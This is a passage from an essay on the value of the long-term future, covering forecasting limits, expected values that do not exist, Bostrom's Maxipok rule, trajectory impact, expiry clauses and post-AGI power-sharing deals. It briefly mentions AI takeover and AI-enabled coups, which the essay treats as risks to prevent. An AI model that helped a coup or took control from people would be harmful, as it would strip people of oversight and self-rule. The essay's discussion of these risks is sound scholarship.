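All these corrections require some evidence to correct, and *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) argues that there may be none. Well-known arguments for preventing extinction depend on people having good lives on average for 100 million to 10 billion years. Most forecasts become unreliable far sooner. In a 20-year study of experts' political and economic predictions, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Some demographers think nobody should forecast population more than about 30 years ahead.

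Kruus adds the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history. Popper reasoned that history depends heavily on what people discover, and nobody can know a future discovery now, because knowing it would mean it had already been made.

Kruus distinguishes two degrees of ignorance. On the strong version, we know nothing about how good the world will be in thousands of years, so the evidence for a good future and a bad one is perfectly balanced and the expected value is zero. Preventing extinction would then do less good per dollar than some global health charities. On the weak version, we know something, but so little that our ignorance should affect our decisions. Kruus thinks the strong version may be plausible and the weak one is probably true.

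If lock-in comes early, forecasters would need to predict only as far ahead as the lock-in. This partly answers doubts about long-range forecasting, as it did doubts about extrapolating past progress. But even a few decades is much longer than the period over which Tetlock's experts showed any skill.

Popper's argument is weaker than it looks when applied to the value of the future. Someone in 1700 could not have predicted the discovery of penicillin, but could reasonably have expected people to use new discoveries mostly to get things they wanted, including cures for disease. Predicting whether the future's value will be positive or negative requires only broad tendencies like this one, but they have to persist. Critics of the argument from good intentions doubt that they will if people redesign their own minds.

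Complete ignorance is also a strong assumption, because even slight evidence would move the expected average away from zero. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the worked estimate of 0.15 is a useful guide, and that the average is otherwise zero. The expected average is then 0.0015, which adds up to 1.5 million good years over a billion years.

The sceptic has a good answer. If the 99% nobody understands has an average of −0.01 instead of zero, because it contains harms nobody has thought of, the expected average becomes about −0.008. When people know very little, a slightly positive or negative average in the part they don't understand can outweigh everything they do know, and no one can say whether that average is positive or negative.

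Crawford makes a different objection, which he calls deep uncertainty. He thinks there is no principled way to assign precise probabilities, because a vast number of factors, many of them unknown, will interact to produce the future. This is different from claiming that good and bad futures are equally likely. Someone who accepts his objection might use ranges, for example by putting the chance of a good society between 10% and 30% and the chance of a bad one between 5% and 20%, keeping the chance of an empty world at 20%, and leaving the rest for a mediocre society.

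If bad societies don't last, the worked estimate is positive everywhere in those ranges, with a minimum of 0.067. If bad societies do last, the estimate can be positive or negative. It runs from −0.05 to about 0.3 when good societies also last, and from −0.13 to 0.05 when they don't. So someone confident that bad societies would be short-lived could call the future good on balance without settling on exact probabilities.

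Crawford could reply that the ranges are as arbitrary as the single numbers they replaced. The reassuring result also depends on valuing a bad year at −1. At −10, the sign of the expected value is uncertain even if neither good nor bad societies last.

### Expected values that do not exist

A more technical challenge would apply even if we knew every probability exactly. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that the future may have no expected value at all. He considers people who accept three common claims: a life matters equally whenever it is lived, an outcome's value is the sum of the value in each life, and the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

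His first example is a gamble called the Pasadena game. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on, with the payoffs growing and alternating between positive and negative. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Adding the terms in this order gives a sum that approaches about 0.69. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity, so adding them in a different order can produce any total. Nothing about the gamble makes one order correct, so it has no expected value. Banning infinite outcomes does not solve the problem, because every possible payoff is already finite.

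The Agnesi game has the same fault. Its payoff v can be any number, with probability density

p(v) = 1/(π(1 + v²)).

The curve looks like an ordinary bell curve centred on zero, but its tails are much thicker. For large payoffs, doubling the amount roughly halves the chance of getting at least that much. Payoffs between 1,000 and 2,000 therefore add about 0.22 to the expected value, as do payoffs between 2,000 and 4,000 and each doubling after that. The negative side subtracts the same amounts. Adding up the payoffs equally far in both directions gives zero, but going twice as far on the positive side gives about 0.22.

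If there is any chance that the future contains one of these gambles, the expected value of the whole future is also undefined. One might reasonably claim to know that nobody will ever play the Pasadena game, so Wilkinson's main argument instead starts from a date so distant that we can infer almost nothing specific from present evidence about what happens afterwards. Giving life no chance of surviving past that date would be very overconfident. He argues that a reasonable probability distribution for the value of everything after it plausibly has an undefined expected value too.

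If so, expected value theory can't rank any two options, however different they seem. It can't even rank an option as equal to itself.

The worked estimate avoids this problem because it stops after a billion years and limits how good or bad any year can be. A total with fixed upper and lower limits always has an expected value. Physics might set such limits, since a civilisation can reach only a finite amount of matter and energy. But anyone who thinks current physics might be wrong about this can't treat the limits as certain, and the thick tails may return.

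Another option is to give up neutrality about risk, for instance by giving outcomes less weight the more extreme they are. Wilkinson discusses this but does not endorse it. He prefers to keep all three claims and extend expected value theory to handle these distributions. Many of the extensions philosophers have proposed are too weak for the choices people actually face, but he describes a stronger one that may succeed.

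There is a good reason to want some extension of expected value theory. Suppose two policies lead to the same Agnesi distribution, except that the second adds 1 to the value of every outcome. Neither policy has an expected value, but the second is clearly better, because their shared uncertainty cancels out when we compare them. Comparing the whole future with an empty universe is harder, because all the uncertainty is on one side and none of it cancels. That comparison requires a theory that can assign a value to the entire distribution.

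## What the estimate implies for choosing between actions

An estimate of the future's value bears most directly on efforts to prevent extinction, because it shows whether the future would be better than an empty one. People can also try to improve the societies that might last, or to delay irreversible choices.

The worked estimate over a billion years shows how much the first two aims can differ in value. In the table, a bad year is worth −1 and values are in millions of good years. The middle column lowers the chance of an empty world from 20% to 19% and raises the other chances in proportion. The last column moves one percentage point of probability from the bad society to the good one.

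| Which societies last the full billion years | Empty world 1 point less likely | 1 point moved from bad to good |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad | +1.9 | +20 |
| Only good | +3.1 | +10.1 |
| Neither | +1.1 | +2 |
| Only bad | −0.15 | +11.9 |

Moving one percentage point of probability from a bad society to a good one is worth more in every row, but it may also be much harder. Lowering a bad society's chance of lasting from 100% to 99% adds about 1 million good years, even if that society remains just as likely to arise.

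### Bostrom's rule

The case for putting extinction prevention first goes back to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which argued that every year of delay in settling space means losing a huge number of happy lives, but that safety matters far more than speed. For example, a century's delay loses one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, so it is worth accepting if it raises the chance of having that future by a larger fraction than that.

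Bostrom later proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He counts both extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok also means trying to prevent a permanent global tyranny.

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) objected that Bostrom's reasoning supports a broader aim than reducing existential risk, namely improving any feature of the far future that depends on what happens now. The US Constitution, for example, could easily have been different, and it is now hard to change. Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is more useful when likely futures divide more sharply into very good and very bad ones. He also warned that people who keep weakening a principle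 to make it more accurate end up with "do what is best", which is correct but useless.

This reply assumes that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value, whatever anyone does. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy" in *Beyond Existential Risk*. If the futures within each group differ little in value, only the chance of ending up in the good group matters. People who expect powerful AI to bring either near-utopia or extinction hold a version of this view.

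Dichotomy might be true if decent societies reliably improve until they are near-best, or if value has a low ceiling. It might also be true if the best use of resources produces over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use, since a future without that use would then be nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this last idea. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, but people in MacAskill and Assadi's straw polls generally refused a 50% risk of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

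They also argue that the fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't imply that almost every likely one is. Hardly any possible arrangement of matter is a working car, for example, yet General Motors reliably makes cars.

Even if the best uses of space are thousands of times better than the rest, different groups may control different parts of it. If people who want the best uses own 30% of the galaxies, and value is linear in resources, the future is worth about 0.3 of the best possible one, which is neither near zero nor near the maximum. Someone who could raise that share to 31% would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

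### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action x with a baseline b, in which someone wastes the time or money they could have used. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if they take the action, and Kx is the expected value of the future if they take it and no catastrophe happens. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth 0, the action changes the expected value by

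PxKx − PbKb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term on the right, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the action's existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, Px(Kx − Kb), is its trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. Maxipok works well if the actions with the greatest total impact also have nearly the greatest existential impact.

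In their counterexample, small terrorist groups could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

With Kb set at 1, Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1, or +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The world government lowers the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, but it is still the better choice under Maxipok, which includes only the existential impact.

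The result depends on how long the harm lasts. If the government's effects disappeared after a tenth of civilisation's lifetime, and value were spread evenly over time, the loss would be 0.5% instead of 5%. The expected value would then be 0.995, and creating the government would be the better choice. The two options would be equally good if the effects lasted a fifth of civilisation's lifetime. Anyone who thinks that institutions always decay long before then can accept every other number in the example and still favour Maxipok.

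### Replies in defence of the rule

Defenders of Maxipok point out that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so one counterexample doesn't refute it. Critics would have to show that people would usually do better with another rule. MacAskill and Assadi suggest focusing on "grand challenges", events where the decisions people make change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This approach covers more of what matters than Maxipok does, but it is harder to apply because people first have to estimate the change.

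Another reply is that most large lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes. If most things that could permanently steer civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of its potential value, preventing them already falls under Maxipok. Bostrom made a similar point to Beckstead, saying that permanent lock-in to a "radically suboptimal state" is an existential risk.

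This reply narrows the disagreement considerably, since both sides would work to prevent a permanent dictatorship. But it also makes the rule depend on where the threshold lies, and Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that writers disagree about exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe. With a threshold of 0.1, the rule treats raising the value of a locked-in future from 0.09 to 0.11 as avoiding catastrophe, but gives no weight to raising it from 0.11 to 0.9. The reply works only if few likely futures have values between 0.11 and 0.9.

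Even if dividing space among very many groups made the future's total value predictable, surviving until the division would not necessarily be the main task. Suppose a thousand equal groups each have an independent 10% chance of using their share ideally, and otherwise produce nothing of value. The future would then nearly always be worth between 0.07 and 0.13. Raising each group's chance from 10% to 11% would still increase the future's expected value by a tenth, as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 88%.

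The rule's practical advantage is that rivals can agree on it. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but trying to agree on which values should last could divide them.

MacAskill and Assadi reject the argument that we should focus on survival because only extinction has permanent effects. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Even if the premise were true, they argue, it would support a narrower rule than Maxipok, which is to keep some civilisation descended from ours in existence. Preventing an AI takeover would then no longer be a priority, because the AIs would probably continue civilisation.

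### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives a different reason to favour survival, which is that we could be uncertain whether civilisation will flourish and still have little power to change it. By analogy, a city bill might have even odds of passing because the councillors are undecided, in which case lobbying could easily change the result. But if the councillors will all follow a mayor who has already decided, and nobody outside knows which way, the odds are still even to outsiders but lobbying is nearly useless.

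In Forethought's model, a unit of effort always shifts the log-odds of success, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by the same amount α. The resulting increase in the probability p is about α × p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and almost nothing near 0 or 100%. If p itself is uncertain, with average p̄, the expected increase is

α × [p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)],

where Var(p) is the variance of the forecaster's estimate. With the same average, more uncertainty about the true chance therefore means less expected influence.

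Suppose a forecaster thinks civilisation has a 10% chance of flourishing. If the true chance is definitely 10%, effort raises it by 0.09α. If the forecaster instead thinks there is a 90% probability that the true chance is 0.1% and a 10% probability that it is 99%, the average is still about 10%, but the expected increase is only 0.0019α, about 48 times smaller.

Forethought's own estimate is less polarised. Under it, the expected effect of work on flourishing falls by about 60%. The expected effect of work on survival falls less, because there is more evidence about how hard survival is. Nuclear near misses show that survival is not guaranteed, and a world that mostly stopped developing new technology could probably survive. Compared with work on flourishing, work on survival looks about twice as good as it did before.

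Doubling the relative value of survival does not make it a higher priority than flourishing under MacAskill's illustrative figures of 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, if the second figure is treated as the chance of a mostly great future. Before the doubling, the same shift in log-odds adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.072, to the expected value if applied to flourishing, and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.016, if applied to survival. The doubling reduces the ratio between these gains from 4.5 to about 2.25. If the chance of survival were only 50%, the doubling would make survival matter slightly more than flourishing.

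These comparisons assume that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of survival and flourishing equally, which nobody has measured. Work on flourishing might be easier because it is neglected. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), MacAskill calculated that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all by 0.1 percentage points. He didn't expect governments to spend that much, but people have a selfish reason to pay for survival that they don't have for improving the distant future.

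Forethought also recommends acting as if the factor one isn't working on will turn out well. In the earlier example, the well-run world had a Flourishing of 19% and the badly run one 1%. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point in the well-run world is therefore worth as much as reducing it by 19 points in the badly run one. So people trying to prevent extinction should prefer methods that work in worlds likely to go well if they survive.

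### Delay and expiry dates

People who don't know which choice is right may do better to keep their options open. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, and negotiations for a permanent arrangement started five years later. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

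Forethought thinks this approach especially suits the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space, where almost nobody has studied the options. A new space treaty could require international consent before anyone claims resources outside the solar system, and few people would currently object. AI might do centuries' worth of thinking in 20 years, so an expiry date could also depend on how much computation society has done.

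An expiry clause raises a law's exit rate. If people must renew a law every 20 years and have a 10% chance of dropping it each time, it lasts 200 years on average. If they have a 50% chance of dropping a bad law each time, it lasts only 40 years on average. But a bad law won't end sooner if the people who benefit from it control the vote. Expiry clauses therefore protect against honest mistakes much better than against dictators. Forethought pairs them with measures against AI-enabled coups, such as training AI to refuse to help with one.

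Slowing AI development would delay many irreversible choices at once. Rivals would be tempted to cheat, but Forethought thinks American and Chinese leaders would both dislike an economy that doubled every six months, and could repeatedly check on each other. A country with a large lead could also slow down alone. However, a single leading project would increase the risk that one group ends up ruling everyone, which is the kind of lock-in the slowdown was meant to prevent.

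### Agreements that cannot wait

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that delay can also eliminate opportunities, because some agreements about the future are possible only while neither side knows which will end up better off.

Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is equally valuable to them. Each would therefore value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, which is halfway between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale. An agreement to split the resources would give each side 5,000.

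If the two sides wait until the United States has a 99% chance of winning, the gamble is worth about 9,120 units to it, so it would refuse an equal split. Both sides would accept an equal split only while each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. An expiry date on the deal would recreate this problem, because the stronger side could demand better terms at renewal. Both sides might then race to be stronger by that date, and the original deal could collapse.

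Individuals could make similar bargains. Someone who would care much more about having resources if moral realism is true could agree to receive money if it is true and pay if it is false. An AI that both sides trust could judge whether it is true.

The large gain in the example comes from valuing resources logarithmically. Someone who values them linearly gets 5,000.5 units on average from the gamble, so an equal split gives them no direct benefit. Forethought gives other reasons to prefer an equal split, including that two powers could trade and that no single autocrat would rule everyone.

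In the comments on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), OscarD worries that two powers spreading through space might threaten or fight each other, and would prefer them to build a joint superintelligence with influence for both. Michael Dickens would rather they agreed not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe.

People could also sign away things they don't yet understand. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the nation's wealth. Most sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. Forethought suggests capping what anyone can stake at perhaps 10% of their future resources, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. In the comments, Owen Cotton-Barratt goes further and proposes that the parties agree only on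 general principles and leave wiser successors to work out the terms.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Uncertainty about who will win makes it easier to agree on how to divide power, but it is no reason to decide now how each side should use its share. A treaty could permanently guarantee each side a minimum share and set expiry dates for its other terms. The main danger is that the treaty might protect governments instead of their people and so help a dictatorship last.

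### If the future's expected value is negative

Someone who expects the future to be worse than nothing has a negative Kb, which reverses the sign of existential impact but not of trajectory impact. If a bad year is worth −10 in the worked estimate, and good and bad societies both last, making an empty world one percentage point less likely lowers expected value by the equivalent of 9.4 million good years. Moving one percentage point of probability from the bad society to the good one raises it by 110 million. Pessimists should therefore put less effort into measures that only prevent extinction, and more into preventing the worst societies or making them easier to escape.

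Optimists and pessimists should also judge delay differently, because slower space settlement would prevent some years that optimists expect to be good and pessimists expect to be bad. Pessimists also have more reason to lock in a few prohibitions early, such as a ban on creating minds that suffer. In the same estimate, guaranteeing that any bad society would end after 100 million years is worth about nine times as much as it would be if a bad year were worth only −1.

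*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that if a future cannot be much better than the common-sense utopia but can be bad without limit, even a one in 10²² chance that people fill every reachable star system with suffering could make survival bad in expectation. Promoting extinction might then seem to be among the best things anyone could do. MacAskill and Assadi do not recommend this, but present it as a problem for defending Maxipok with such views.

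People who think the future's expected value is negative still have strong reasons not to try to end humanity. Killing people would be terribly wrong on almost any moral view, whatever an estimate of the far future implied. The estimate is also far too sensitive to its assumptions to justify an irreversible act, since it can change from negative to positive depending on the weight given to suffering or the chance that bad societies last. Whatever replaced humanity might also be worse.

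Even if the future's expected value is negative, most catastrophes would make it worse. *How to Make the Future Better* observes that pandemics are far more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone, and predicts that the survivors' culture would be less trusting and cooperative. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the future is worth −0.1, and a disaster that left survivors would lower this to −0.12. The disaster reduces expected value unless it has more than about a 17% chance of killing everyone. Pessimists should therefore usually try to prevent wars and pandemics, as optimists do.

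Someone who can't tell whether Kb is positive or negative can still use the second term of the formula to choose between actions. If Kb seems equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, existential impact averages zero, but an action that would raise the future's value by 0.01 in either case is worth 0.01 multiplied by the chance of survival.
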